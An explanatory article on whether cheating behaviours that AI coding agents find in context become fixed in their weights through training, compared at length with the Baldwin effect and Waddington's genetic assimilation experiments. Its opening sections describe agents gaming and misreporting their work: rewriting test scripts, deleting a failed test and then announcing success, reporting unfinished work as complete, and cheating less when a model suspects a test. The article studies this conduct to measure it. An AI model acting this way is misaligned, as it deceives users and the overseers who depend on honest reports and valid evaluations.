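# Whether behaviors an AI agent discovers in context become fixed in its weights through training

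## What it means for a behavior to move from context into weights

A language model working as an agent can discover a new way to do a task from feedback, hints or its own failed attempts, while its weights stay the same. Developers often train the model further on records of such work. A behavior that began as a reaction to one situation can then become something the model does by default, which matters most when nobody wanted the behavior.

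Suppose a coding agent is working in a folder like those in *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for cheating by coding agents. The folder holds a problem statement, a solution file, some test cases, and a script that runs the solution on them. On its first try, the agent writes an honest solution that fails several tests, and it gets a low score and a request to reflect on how it could do better. In its reflection, the agent notes that the script alone decides the score and that it is free to edit the script. On its second try, it rewrites the script so that every test passes, and it gets a perfect score without solving the problem.

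The example is invented, but researchers have recorded similar behavior. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI models of that year a task that gave full reward only if the model reported an unfinished checklist as complete. gpt-4o-mini never did this in more than 10,000 separate attempts, but it did in 2% of runs when it could see its low reward, reflect and try again. Agents also tamper with tests in ordinary use. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) found severe misreporting of success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. In one session, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then announced that the tests were converted.

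### Weights and context

A language model is a neural network made of simple, connected computing units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly the units affect one another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as repeatedly adjusting these numbers using examples. Once training stops, the weights are the same in every new conversation, and nothing a user types changes them.

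The context is everything the model receives as input when it produces its next words, including the instructions, the request, the files it has opened, and its earlier attempts and their scores. The model's output depends on both its weights and its context, so the same weights can produce quite different behavior when the context changes, which is called in-context adaptation. In the opening example, the weights are identical on both tries, but the context on the second try also includes a failure, a low score and a paragraph of reflection, which make editing the script a likely next step.

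Context can have a large effect on whether an agent cheats. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in coding benchmarks to contradict the written specification, so that an agent could pass only by cheating. On one set of these tasks, changes in the wording of the prompt moved GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. Letting agents resubmit after feedback had a much smaller average effect, raising the rate across models from 33% to 38% on a harder set. Another agent's behavior can also act as a cue. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the shared record broke the rule, compared with 4% of agents that saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 of its cases. A model's weights determine how it responds to a context, so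 a cue that strongly affects one model may have no effect on another.

The scaffold is everything around the model that helps it explore, such as hints, reflection prompts, memory, tools and retries. *SIA* (2026) splits an agent along similar lines, separating the weights from the standing instructions, the code that routes tool calls and the code that extracts the answer. Some scaffolds keep a file of notes that the agent reads at the start of each task, so a lesson stored there outlasts the conversation even though the weights have not changed. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) therefore treats saved text, the selection of outputs and weight updates as separate places where reward hacking can arise, which differ in what persists and in what people can inspect. A person can find and delete a bad lesson in a notes file, but cannot do this with the weights.

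### How transcripts become training data

A transcript is the full record of an agent's attempt at a task, including its reasoning, its tool calls and their results. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks and a grader scores each attempt. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly so that the steps in high-scoring transcripts become more probable and the steps in low-scoring ones less so. After many of these adjustments, the model tends to behave in the ways that scored well.

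Expert iteration is a simpler version of the same idea. The developer samples many attempts, discards those that score below a threshold, and fine-tunes the model on the rest, training it further to reproduce them. McKee-Reid and colleagues used this method, with one round of sampling and fine-tuning per task.

Unless the developer adds a check, neither procedure accounts for how an attempt earned its score, so the attempt in which the agent rewrote the test script goes into the training set as a success. What the model learns from it depends partly on how much of the preceding context the developer keeps. Keeping the whole transcript trains the model to edit the script after a failure, a low score and a reflection, while keeping only the second try, placed directly under the original task, trains it to edit the script straight away. The formula for the training update shows exactly where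 the two datasets differ.

Keeping the earlier attempts is common, and there are good reasons for it. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) collect coding transcripts of up to three turns, cut them into partial transcripts, and train the model to write the next program given the earlier programs and the feedback on them. They want the model to repair its own code well, which requires broken code in the context.

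### Discovery and disposition

Reward hacking, which some authors call specification gaming, means scoring well on the measured reward without doing the intended task. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts it into two overlapping kinds. In the first, the reward is flawed, and the agent does something the scoring rules permit but the designers did not want. In the second, the reward is reasonable but the environment is too loose, so the agent can get around the challenge through a bug or an omission. Rewriting the test script is mostly the second kind, because the designers left the script open to editing. An exploit is one particular way of reward hacking, and a single folder can allow several. In *EvilGenie*, for example, an agent can also hard-code the expected answers into its solution or have the solution read them from the file of test cases.

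An exploit that appears once is a discovery, and it shows little more than that the model can produce the behavior in at least one context. A disposition is a tendency for the behavior to recur when the model starts with no memory of the earlier success, and measuring one takes many runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports on a tracker by the AI safety firm Gray Swan that puts each model through 25 scenarios and repeats every variant five times. At the tracker's launch in December 2026, cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

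Chen and colleagues make a related distinction between reward hacking that a model acquires through weight updates in training and in-context reward hacking, which needs no update. The two can look identical in a transcript. A recurring behavior may come from the weights or from a scaffold that supplies the same cue every time. For instance, the coding agents in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) were all told at the start that their previous three attempts had failed and that the team lead had criticized them, because in an earlier study by the same researchers repeated failure was the only pressure that raised cheating. An agent that cheats whenever it is told this has a disposition of a kind, but one that depends on hearing about failure and criticism.

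### Three results of training, and four rates to tell them apart

Training on transcripts that contain the exploit may leave the model no more likely to use it than before, so the behavior survives only in the old transcripts. Useful knowledge can be lost in the same way. In *SE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for storing knowledge in weights, standard reinforcement learning scored zero on knowledge that had been in the context, although supervised fine-tuning did store it.

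The behavior may instead become cue-dependent, meaning that training has strengthened it but it appears only when the context contains the cue that brings it out, such as the low score and the request to reflect. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simple example from mathematics. A hint to try factoring suggests a step the model could have taken by itself, but if the hint states the finished factorization, a success that relies on it is unlikely to carry over to the same question without the hint.

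Finally, the behavior may be assimilated, meaning that it appears in a fresh context without the cue or scaffold that first produced it. Researchers who want this because the behavior is useful tend to call it internalization. *Towards Effective Experiential Learning* (2026) defines internalization as absorbing reasoning patterns into the model's parameters instead of relying on experience supplied with the input.

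A tester needs four rates to tell these results apart. The tester runs the model on the same tasks before and after training, both with and without the cue. Each run starts in a fresh context with any saved notes removed. The table gives invented figures for how often an agent edits the test script.

| Result (all rates invented) | Before training, with cue | Before training, without cue | After training, with cue | After training, without cue |
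|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | 20% | 1% | 19% | 1% |
| Cue-dependent | 20% | 1% | 85% | 2% |
| Assimilated | 20% | 1% | 88% | 70% |

In the first row, the agent still edits the script about a fifth of the time when it sees a low score. It rediscovers the exploit at the same rate as before training, so training has added nothing. In the second row, training has had a large effect, but only when the cue is present. Only in the last row does the behavior also occur outside the situation that produced it. Real results will often fall in between. A model that shows the behavior 85% of the time with the cue and 30% without it has assimilated part of the behavior, and reporting both numbers is more informative than arguing over the label.

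All four measurements are necessary. For example, a tester who doesn't measure how often the model edits test scripts before training, with no cue present, cannot rule out that it did so all along. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) lacks a measurement from before training. Gui put frontier models in an environment from which the answer could not leak, and on the hardest problems nearly every model still tried to recover it, searching the repository's history and then the wider file system. Gui takes the habit to be a shortcut that the models learned in training environments where the answer did leak. That is plausible, and it would explain why they search where there is nothing to find. But Gui measured the rates in finished models, and a general tendency to look everywhere when stuck would produce much the same transcripts.

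All four rates are available for a wanted behavior. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) trained an agent to finish tasks without using more authority than they require, under a long prompt with reminders to do so, and then tested it under a one-line prompt. Training raised the success rate from 61.65% to 97.63% with the long prompt and from 57.95% to 97.39% with the short one. The trained behavior clearly does not depend on the reminders. But it hardly depended on them before training either, since removing them lowered the untrained model's success rate by less than four points, so the experiment is a weak test of whether the behavior moved from the context into the weights. Errors in which the agent succeeded but used excess authority also doubled under the short prompt, from 0.73% to 1.46%, an increase that is small in absolute terms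 but in a worrying direction.

Measuring rare behaviors takes many runs. An exploit with a true rate of 1% will fail to appear in 100 attempts more than a third of the time, so a tester can conclude very little from seeing no cases before training and three afterward. Training can also change a model in ways unrelated to the cue, so the best designs include a second model trained without the cue. *PATS* (2026) does this for agents in simulated household tasks. It trains two models from the same checkpoint, one with written advice in its prompt and one without, then compares them with the advice removed from both.

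### What a test without the scaffold can miss

The last column of the table shows how often each model cheats when given the bare task once. The rate is 1% in the lost row and 2% in the cue-dependent row, so a tester who ran only this test would pass both models. But the cue-dependent model edits the test script 85% of the time after a low score. Coding agents routinely encounter failing tests and make second attempts, so users will supply the cue that the tester left out.

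Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found a gap of this kind in *Conditional misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat, then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to code. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of the answers were misaligned, meaning hostile or harmful in ways the user had not asked for. When a system prompt told the model to write its answer as a Python string, the figure was 25%. That cue is an innocent formatting request, but it resembles the training data. A tester who knows that such cues matter could easily not think to try this one.

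The test itself can also be a cue. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task on which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheats and added one line to the prompt to tell the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it tentative. If it holds up, the "without cue" column becomes harder to fill in, because a model that recognizes a test is no longer in a neutral context.

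Biology has a much older version of the problem. A habit that an animal learns dies with the animal, while an inherited habit appears in offspring that never had the experience. The Baldwin effect and genetic assimilation are two accounts of how learning or the environment can shape what later generations inherit. The word "assimilated" is an analogy to these accounts, in which genes correspond to weights and selection to training.

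## How environmentally induced traits became inherited in breeding experiments

In the 1890s, biologists still disagreed about whether offspring can inherit traits their parents acquire during life. Followers of the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck believed they can, so that a habit practiced over many generations becomes an instinct. The German zoologist August Weismann had persuaded many others that they cannot, which left apparent cases of such inheritance unexplained. In 1896, the psychologists James Mark Baldwin and Conwy Lloyd Morgan and the paleontologist Henry Fairfield Osborn each proposed that natural selection could make acquired traits appear to be inherited. Radick recounts in *The Baldwin Effect and the Potentialities for Thoughtful Darwinism around 1900* that Baldwin and Morgan discovered they agreed when both spoke at the same meeting in New York.

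### Baldwin's argument and Simpson's doubts

*A New Factor in Evolution* (Baldwin, 1896) called the process organic selection. It has two phases. In the first, conditions change and the animals that can learn to cope survive, along with the inherited traits that made the learning possible. In the second, which may take many generations, some animals happen to be born with part of the behavior. Selection favors them because they need less learning, and in time the whole behavior can become inborn, even though no parent passes on anything it learned.

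Baldwin imagined creatures that hold things with the thumb and fingers on the same side, until some discover under pressure that the thumb can press from the opposite side. If this grip is so useful that the young that fail to use it die, the survivors will be those clever or imitative enough to learn it. The species can then survive by learning for as long as an instinct takes to evolve. Morgan later called such learned habits the "foster-parents or nurses" of inherited variations, whereas Lamarck's followers had thought the habits produced the variations.

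One gap in the argument is that an animal born with the grip has no advantage for selection to favor if every animal learns it perfectly well. Baldwin answered that instinct is useful in ways that imitation is not, but he said little about when selection would favor instinct. Robinson and Dukas (1999), in *The influence of phenotypic modifications on evolution*, report that critics saw this as a key weakness. They also note that Baldwin allowed for a second outcome, in which a changeable environment keeps the behavior flexible and animals evolve a better ability to adjust. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan put part of the argument into a computer model in 1987.

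Baldwin also saw that a habit can recur in every generation because the young copy the old, which he called social heredity. A behavior that persists for centuries may therefore have no inherited basis of its own. An observer can find out whether it does only by raising young animals that have nobody to copy.

The paleontologist George Gaylord Simpson gave the Baldwin effect its name in a 1953 essay. He broke it into three steps: individuals acquire a useful modification that they cannot pass on, inherited variants with similar effects arise in the population, and selection spreads those variants. Simpson accepted that each step happens and that the steps could happen in this order, but he found "singularly little concrete ground" for thinking that the sequence was common or important. He also saw a dilemma. If the learned habit and the inherited variant arise independently, the Baldwin effect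 is just two successive episodes of ordinary natural selection. If the habit causes the variant, Lamarck's followers were right that acquired traits can be inherited.

Morgan had already described an option between these. In his account, the link between habit and instinct is "indirect and permissive", since the habit keeps the animals alive where the variant is useful but does not produce the variant. This answers the logical objection but does not supply the missing evidence. Natural history is a poor source of that evidence because nobody was there to record the earlier steps, whereas a breeding experiment can record every step.

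### Waddington's flies

The article after Simpson's essay in the June 1953 issue of *Evolution*, Waddington's *Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character* (1953), reported such an experiment. Waddington kept pupae from a wild Edinburgh strain of fruit fly at 40°C for four hours. About a third of the flies emerged with a gap in a small vein that crosses the wing, or without the vein altogether. He called these flies crossveinless, and found none among flies he had not heated. Biologists call such a trait a phenocopy, because it resembles the effect of a mutation although the environment produced it.

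Waddington then bred two lines of flies, heating the pupae in every generation. He bred one line only from flies that had become crossveinless and the other only from flies whose wings had stayed normal. In each generation he also raised some flies from the crossveinless line without heat to see whether the trait would still appear.

| Generation | Crossveinless line, heated | Normal line, heated | Crossveinless line, not heated |
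|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 34% | same stock | none |
| 3 | 23% | 16% | none |
| 5 | 62% | 34% | none |
| 10 | 71% | 24% | none |
| 14 | 79% | 8% | a few flies |
| 16 | 85% | 7% | 1–2% |
| 20 | 98% | 23% | – |
| 23 | 97% | 14% | – |

The jump at generation 5 is partly an artifact of a change in method. Waddington had found that pupae respond most strongly 21 to 23 hours after they form, and from that generation on he heated only pupae of that age, so the response rate rose sharply in both lines. The widening gap between the lines is therefore better evidence of selection than the rise in either one. The normal line also became more responsive again after generation 16, which Waddington could not explain.

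For thirteen generations, selection made the flies more responsive to heat, but the trait never appeared in unheated flies. When a few unheated flies later showed it, Waddington mated them with each other and kept selecting among their descendants without heat. This produced four lines in which 67% to 95% of flies were crossveinless at the ordinary temperature of 25°C. He called the process genetic assimilation. Raju, Xue and Leibler (2023), in *A theoretical perspective on Waddington's genetic assimilation experiments*, define it similarly, as the process by which a trait first induced by an environmental stimulus becomes stably inherited without the stimulus after some generations of selection.

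The assimilated trait still depended partly on the environment. At 18°C, between 99% and 100% of flies in the same four lines were crossveinless. Cold strengthened a trait that heat had first produced, which is odd, but Waddington saw no reason to expect a brief shock and a mild difference in temperature to act in the same way.

Waddington argued that the starting strain already contained many genetic variants that made a fly slightly more or less likely to lose the vein, and that selection had brought them together. This explanation does not require the heat itself to have caused any heritable change. Crosses supported it by showing that variants on several chromosomes contributed, and that those on the X chromosome lay far from the one gene there already known to remove the vein. Waddington reasoned that new mutations could explain the result only if many had arisen within a few generations,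 each in a fair number of flies at once.

Later attempts to produce assimilation from inbred lines provided the most telling control. Noble (2015), in *Conrad Waddington and the origin of epigenetics*, cites Waddington's 1957 book, which reports that these attempts "have remained quite unsuccessful". Flies in an inbred line are almost identical genetically after generations of mating between close relatives. If heat directly made the trait hereditary, it should have done so in these flies too. Their failure to assimilate the trait fits the explanation that selection acts on genetic variants already present, because an inbred line has very few.

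In 1956 Waddington reported a second, more drastic case. He exposed fly eggs to ether vapor, which made some of them develop bithorax, a partly doubled thorax with wing-like structures in place of the small organs that flies use for balance. He bred from the affected flies, and after about 20 generations some flies developed the trait without ether. A follow-up analysis of the assimilated stock found a condition, acting through the mother, that by itself produced some bithorax flies in the next generation. This condition may have been present in a very few flies at the start, or it may have arisen by mutation during the experiment. The bithorax result is therefore weaker evidence than the crossveinless one that selection acted on existing variants.

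### Thresholds and canalization

Thirteen generations passed before the trait appeared without heat, and the usual explanation is a threshold model, which *Evolution of genetic assimilation* sets out for this trait. In this model, a fly loses the crossvein when the amount of some substance in the pupa exceeds a threshold. The amount differs from fly to fly, partly through inheritance and partly by chance. Heating a pupa lowers the threshold, so flies with fairly ordinary amounts lose the vein.

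In a made-up example, the amounts follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of flies fall between 90 and 110. The threshold is 135 without heat and 105 with it.

| Average amount in the population | Crossveinless when heated | Crossveinless when not heated |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (before selection) | 31% | 0.02% |
| 115 (after some selection) | 84% | 2% |
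| 145 (after much more) | nearly 100% | 84% |

Before selection, only about two unheated flies in 10,000 would show the trait, so a breeder who checks a few hundred per generation will probably see none. Heated flies that become crossveinless tend to have more of the substance than average. Some of that surplus is inherited, so breeding from them raises the next generation's average. When the average reaches 115, the figures look much like Waddington's at generation 16. The population moves toward the higher threshold throughout selection, even though the trait seems to appear suddenly in unheated flies.

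In this account, heat makes small inherited differences visible, so that a breeder can select on them, and makes the trait common enough to supply parents. Once the trait appears without heat in a few percent of flies, the breeder can stop using heat, as Waddington did. Selection changes which flies leave offspring, but neither selection nor heat changes any fly's genes, whereas gradient training changes a model's own weights. This account also explains why selection failed in inbred lines. Heat still makes some of these flies crossveinless because they differ by chance, but those differences aren't inherited, so the average doesn't change.

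Waddington preferred to explain the result by canalization. Development is canalized when it reaches much the same outcome despite small differences in genes or surroundings, as when wild flies grow a normal crossvein across a range of ordinary temperatures. He proposed that heat diverts development from its usual path, and that selection then makes the new outcome more common and also buffers it against such differences, until it develops without the heat.

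Waddington's data give only modest support to the idea of canalization, in which development is buffered against variation. A well-buffered trait should not vary much, but in one assimilated line the share of crossveinless flies went from 67% at 25°C to 99% at 18°C, and the defect ranged from a small gap to a missing vein. Waddington had also suggested that some genes might form the new developmental channel while others switched development into it, but he conceded that his crosses showed no clear division between the two. When other geneticists argued that thresholds were enough to explain the results, he replied that their explanation was a simplified version of his. Later theorists have built models with interacting genes in which buffering evolves and contributes to assimilation, so canalization may well play a part in some cases, although the crossveinless flies can be explained without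 it.

### Hornworms that lost or strengthened a response

Waddington's normal line had shown that selection can weaken a response to the environment as well as strengthen it. Yuichiro Suzuki and Frederik Nijhout (2006), in *Evolution of a Polyphenism by Genetic Accommodation*, tested this in the tobacco hornworm, a caterpillar that is normally green. They used a mutant strain whose caterpillars are black and found that a heat shock turned some of them partly green. They then bred one line from the caterpillars that changed color most and another from those that changed least.

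After 13 generations, caterpillars in the low-response line stayed black even when heated. Those in the high-response line responded more strongly than their ancestors, and were black when kept cool and green when kept warm. The black mutation affects juvenile hormone, which regulates insect development, and levels of this hormone had changed along with the color. The hormone corresponds to the imaginary substance in the threshold model.

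Suzuki and Nijhout bred their high-response line the way Waddington bred his crossveinless flies, selecting the animals that responded most to heat in each generation. Waddington's flies eventually showed the trait without heat, but the hornworms only became more responsive to heat, and caterpillars kept cool remained black. Selecting for a strong response therefore does not guarantee assimilation, at least over 13 generations. The induced trait did not become fixed in the line that lost its sensitivity to heat either, because that line stayed black, its original color.

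Biologists now use a broader term, genetic accommodation, for inherited change that follows the appearance of a new induced trait, whether the response grows or shrinks. Crispo (2007), in *The Baldwin Effect and Genetic Assimilation*, uses it to separate two often confused ideas. In the Baldwin effect, plasticity, the capacity of one organism to respond differently to different conditions, determines which organisms survive in a new environment, and selection then acts on inherited variation among the survivors. Genetic assimilation is the narrower process in which an induced trait becomes canalized. It reduces plasticity, while the Baldwin effect can leave plasticity intact or even increase it. Waddington's flies are good evidence for assimilation but only indirect evidence for the Baldwin effect, because they learned nothing and Waddington chose which ones bred, even though losing a crossvein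 did not help them survive the heat.

### Hidden variation or new mutations

The standard explanation of these experiments depends on genetic variants that normally have no visible effect. Suzanne Rutherford and Susan Lindquist (1998), in *Hsp90 as a capacitor for morphological evolution*, proposed a mechanism that could keep such variants hidden. The protein Hsp90 helps other proteins fold and stay stable, including many that control development. Rutherford and Lindquist found a wide range of deformities in the eyes, wings and other parts of flies with a defective copy of the Hsp90 gene. Which deformity appeared depended on the flies' genetic background. After several generations of breeding from affected flies, the deformities became common and persisted even in flies whose Hsp90 was normal.

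They proposed that Hsp90 usually compensates for small genetic defects in other proteins. Heat and other stresses leave less Hsp90 available to do this, so the defects show, and selection can then accumulate them until the trait appears without the stress. This would fit Waddington's results, but Valeria Specchia and colleagues (2010) found that Hsp90 also helps fly cells suppress transposons, stretches of DNA that can copy or move themselves to new places in the genome and damage genes there. Flies short of Hsp90 may therefore acquire new mutations as well as reveal old ones, and the new mutations could have caused some of the deformities.

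In *Canalization by Selection of de Novo Induced Mutations* (2017), Laura Fanti, Lucia Piacentini and colleagues repeated Waddington's procedure. They heated flies and bred from those with unusual traits until the traits were fixed. They then examined the DNA, which Waddington could not have done in 1953. Every fixed trait they analyzed came from a new deletion or a transposon insertion. In their account, heat produces the phenocopies and separately causes mutations in the cells that make eggs and sperm. A breeder who keeps selecting the same trait will sooner or later pick up a mutation that causes it, so the induced trait will appear to have become inherited.

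New mutations are a serious alternative explanation, so it is unsafe to assume that any given case of assimilation came from existing variants. They explain the 1953 flies less well. Waddington's lines differed in many genes, and a single new mutation would not explain why the two selected lines had already begun to separate by generation 3. The failures with inbred lines are also evidence against new mutations, since heat should cause mutations in those flies too. This evidence is not conclusive, because strains can differ in how active their transposons are, and a rare mutation could easily fail to appear. Both processes may occur, and new mutations are more plausible where one genetic change has a large effect, as perhaps in the bithorax stock.

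Even if Fanti and colleagues are right about most cases, their findings do not support Lamarckian inheritance. One of the inherited variants they isolated had appeared without any matching phenocopy, which suggests that the DNA damage heat causes is unrelated to the traits it induces in the body. Waddington had made a similar point in 1953. Missing crossveins do not help a fly withstand heat, and he expected that he could have assimilated any of the other deformities the heat shock produced by breeding from the flies that had them.

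### How often it happens in nature

The experiments show that selection can turn an induced trait into one that appears without the original stimulus, sometimes within 20 generations. They are much weaker evidence about wild populations, because Waddington picked a trait of no known use, applied the same shock in every generation, and allowed only affected flies to breed. In the wild, the same environmental condition would have to recur for many generations, the induced trait would have to be useful, and a fixed trait would have to do better than a flexible one. Ernst Mayr, a leading evolutionary biologist of the mid-20th century, objected that advocates of the Baldwin effect simply assumed the last of these requirements. A flexible trait will often do better where the environment keeps changing.

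Assimilation is also hard to recognize after the fact. Ostriches hatch with calluses where their skin will later rub against the ground. Waddington thought that friction had once produced the calluses in each bird, and that selection had since made them develop without it. The embryologist Gavin de Beer replied that ordinary mutation and selection could have produced them. Both histories would result in the same hatchling, so there is no obvious way to tell from a modern ostrich which one occurred.

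Comparing related populations of different ages avoids part of this difficulty. Fabien Aubret and Richard Shine (2009) studied tiger snakes on Australian islands, where large prey favors a large head. In recently established populations, snakes developed large heads through plasticity, while in much older populations the trait was inherited. Assimilation would produce this pattern, although nobody observed a single population change from plastic to inherited large heads. A 2023 analysis of gene activity in populations adapting to new environments found few cases of assimilation, which suggests it is rare, though a change in gene activity is not the same as a change in a visible trait.

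Griffiths (2003), in *Beyond the Baldwin Effect*, thinks Simpson was probably right that the Baldwin effect is possible and may have happened, but doesn't have major implications for evolutionary theory. Crispo is more hopeful and proposes that both the Baldwin effect and genetic assimilation could contribute to evolutionary diversification. They disagree mostly about how often these processes occur, and the evidence from a few well-studied snakes and a survey of gene activity is not enough to settle the question.

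## When learning speeds up inherited change and when it holds it back

Baldwin said little about when selection would favor an instinct over a habit that every animal can learn. Breeding experiments are poorly suited to this question because, as Downing (2009) notes in *Computational Explorations of the Baldwin Effect*, insects breed quickly but learn little, while animals that learn a lot breed slowly. Since the 1980s, researchers have studied the question in computer models, where they can choose what the animals inherit, how they learn and how much learning reduces their fitness. Results from these models suggest that learning can help selection produce a trait that would otherwise almost never evolve, but that easy learning also removes most of the selection pressure for the trait to become inborn.

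### Twenty genes and one good combination

Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, imagined an animal whose brain has 20 possible connections. The animal benefits only if all 20 are correct. Each connection has its own gene, which comes in three forms. A 1 makes the connection correct for life, a 0 makes it wrong for life, and a ? lets the animal set it by learning.

The animal in this model learns by guessing. On each of up to 1,000 trials, it sets all its switches at random, and it stops if it finds the good combination. Hinton and Nowlan assumed that the animal can recognize success. An animal with even one 0 can never succeed.

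An animal's fitness determines its chance of becoming a parent. Harvey (1993), in *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks*, gives the formula as

F = 1 + 19 × (1000 − i) / 1000

where i is the trial on which the animal succeeds. An animal born with the good combination needs no trials and scores 20. One that finds it on trial 500 scores 10.5, and one that never finds it scores 1. The population has 1,000 animals, and in the first generation each gene has a 25% chance of being a 1, a 25% chance of being a 0 and a 50% chance of being a ?. Offspring combine the genes of two parents. They inherit nothing their parents learned, so a parent that has found the right setting for a ? still passes on a ?.

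Without learning, this problem is nearly hopeless. If every gene is a 1 or a 0 with equal probability, a random animal has the good combination with probability 1/2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. Turney points out in *How to Shift Bias* that fifty generations of 1,000 animals make only 50,000 tries. That gives less than a 5% chance of producing the combination even once. Selection cannot build it up in small steps, because an animal with 19 correct genes has no more offspring than one with none. Hinton and Nowlan's runs without learning never solved the problem.

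Learning greatly improves the odds of finding the good combination. An animal with ten 1s and ten ?s has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success on each trial, or about a 62% chance over 1,000 trials. Only about three animals in 1,000 start without any 0s, but Harvey calculates a 43% chance that at least one animal in the first generation finds the good combination. The table compares Harvey's average fitness figures for animals whose remaining genes are learnable with those for animals whose remaining genes are wrong.

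| Genes that are not yet 1s | Average fitness if they are ?s | Fitness if they are 0s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 19.96 | 1 |
| 3 | 19.85 | 1 |
| 5 | 19.39 | 1 |
| 8 | 15.23 | 1 |
| 10 | 7.87 | 1 |
| 12 | 3.14 | 1 |
| 15 | 1.29 | 1 |

In the last column, all the reward is at a single point, and nothing nearby indicates where it is. Fitness rises more gradually in the middle column, where an animal with eight ?s has nearly five times the fitness of one with twelve, so selection can accumulate 1s a few at a time. Houghton (2024) explains in *Cooperation as well as learning* that learning gives value to an incomplete set of correct genes that would otherwise be useless.

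In Hinton and Nowlan's run, the 0s soon disappeared. After 50 generations, about 55% of the genes were 1s and 45% were ?s, which gives an average fitness of about 11.6.

### Why some genes stayed learnable

An average animal at the end of that run still had to learn nine of its 20 connections. The run therefore showed that selection favors the ability to learn, but it did not show that inborn traits replace learned ones. Hinton and Nowlan's explanation was that a few trials are nearly always enough to set the last few connections. The table supports this, since replacing the last ? with a 1 raises fitness by only 0.2%.

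Harvey ran the model 20 times for 500 generations each and found that between 6% and 20% of the genes were still ?s. He could not reproduce the 45% figure, and suspected that the original program had a quirk or that the graph was only meant as a rough sketch. In all but one of his runs, at least one of the 20 positions had a ? in every animal in the population. Because the model has no mutation, a 1 could never return there.

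Weak selection was only part of the cause. The first animal to succeed can have nearly 20 times as many offspring as its neighbors, and within about ten generations at least half of the population's genes typically come from it. Its ?s spread along with its 1s, even though they give it no advantage over an animal with a 1 in the same place. Geneticists call this hitchhiking. After that, chance differences in which animals reproduce can easily eliminate 1s where they have become rare.

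Fontanari and Santos (2017) argued in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* that a convincing demonstration requires all the ?s to disappear as well. They ran the model at least 100,000 times, each time until every animal was genetically identical. With Hinton and Nowlan's settings, 16.7% of runs ended with 1s in all 20 positions, after an average of about 2,000 generations. They estimated that without learning this would happen in about one run in ten million. Learning therefore makes the inborn solution far more likely, but about five runs in six still end with at least one gene fixed in another form.

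The size of this advantage depends on the starting population. In the comparison above, only a quarter of the genes start as 1s. An earlier paper, *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* (Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari, 2014), started with half 1s and half 0s and found that selection without learning has a reasonable chance of success. A formula that Fontanari and Santos fitted to their later results gives a chance of about 14%. In the 2014 simulations, the good combination spread quickly once an animal had it, although Hinton and Nowlan had expected mating to break it up. If a few genes start as learnable and the rest are split equally between 1s and 0s, the chance of success is lower than with no learnable genes.

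The problem in Hinton and Nowlan's model is also unusual. Ancel (2000), in *Undermining the Baldwin expediting effect*, objects that models in which learning speeds up evolution assume one ideal form and treat all others as equally bad. If partial solutions are useful, selection can already improve on them gradually without learning. Hinton and Nowlan had conceded much of this, writing that the effect would be of little interest to biologists who think evolution mostly faces problems of that kind. Their model is good evidence that learning can help evolution reach a solution when partial solutions are useless, but it provides little evidence of how often evolution needs that help.

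### How easy learning hides genetic differences

The same table shows learning holding back inherited change. When an animal has 19 correct genes and one 0, changing the 0 to a 1 multiplies its fitness by 20. When the remaining gene is a ?, changing it to a 1 multiplies its fitness by only 1.002, because the animal already gets nearly all the benefit by learning. Selection therefore barely favors an animal born with the full solution over one that has to learn the last part.

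Biologists and modelers call this the hiding effect. Paenke, Kawecki and Sendhoff (2006) credit the term to Giles Mayley in *On the Influence of Lifetime Learning on Selection Pressure*, where they work out when the effect occurs. Suppose one animal has an inborn fitness of 2 and another has 4, so the better one leaves twice as many offspring. If learning adds 4 to each, they have 6 and 8, and the better animal's advantage shrinks from 100% to 33%. If learning doubles both, selection is exactly as strong as before. Learning speeds up evolution only if it multiplies the genetically better animal's fitness by a larger factor, as when it raises 2 to 3 and 4 to 12. Paenke and colleagues report that an experiment by Mery and Kawecki found that learning can both speed up and slow down evolution in fruit flies.

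More learning can therefore make assimilation less likely. Fontanari and Santos found that the population was most likely to end up with all 1s when each animal had about 250 trials, rather than 1,000. With very few trials, hardly any animal learns the solution, and with very many, animals with several ?s do almost as well as those born with none. Natural selection favors individuals with more trials even beyond the best number for assimilation, although the extra trials make the population less likely to evolve the inborn trait.

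Mayley (1996), in *No Pain, No Gain*, argued that the trait becomes inborn only if learning has disadvantages. Learning takes energy the animal could use elsewhere. It also takes time, during which the animal performs badly, and involves mistakes, some of which can be fatal. Once every animal can learn the useful behavior, they all benefit equally from it but differ in how much they lose while learning it. Animals born closer to the behavior lose less, so selection favors them.

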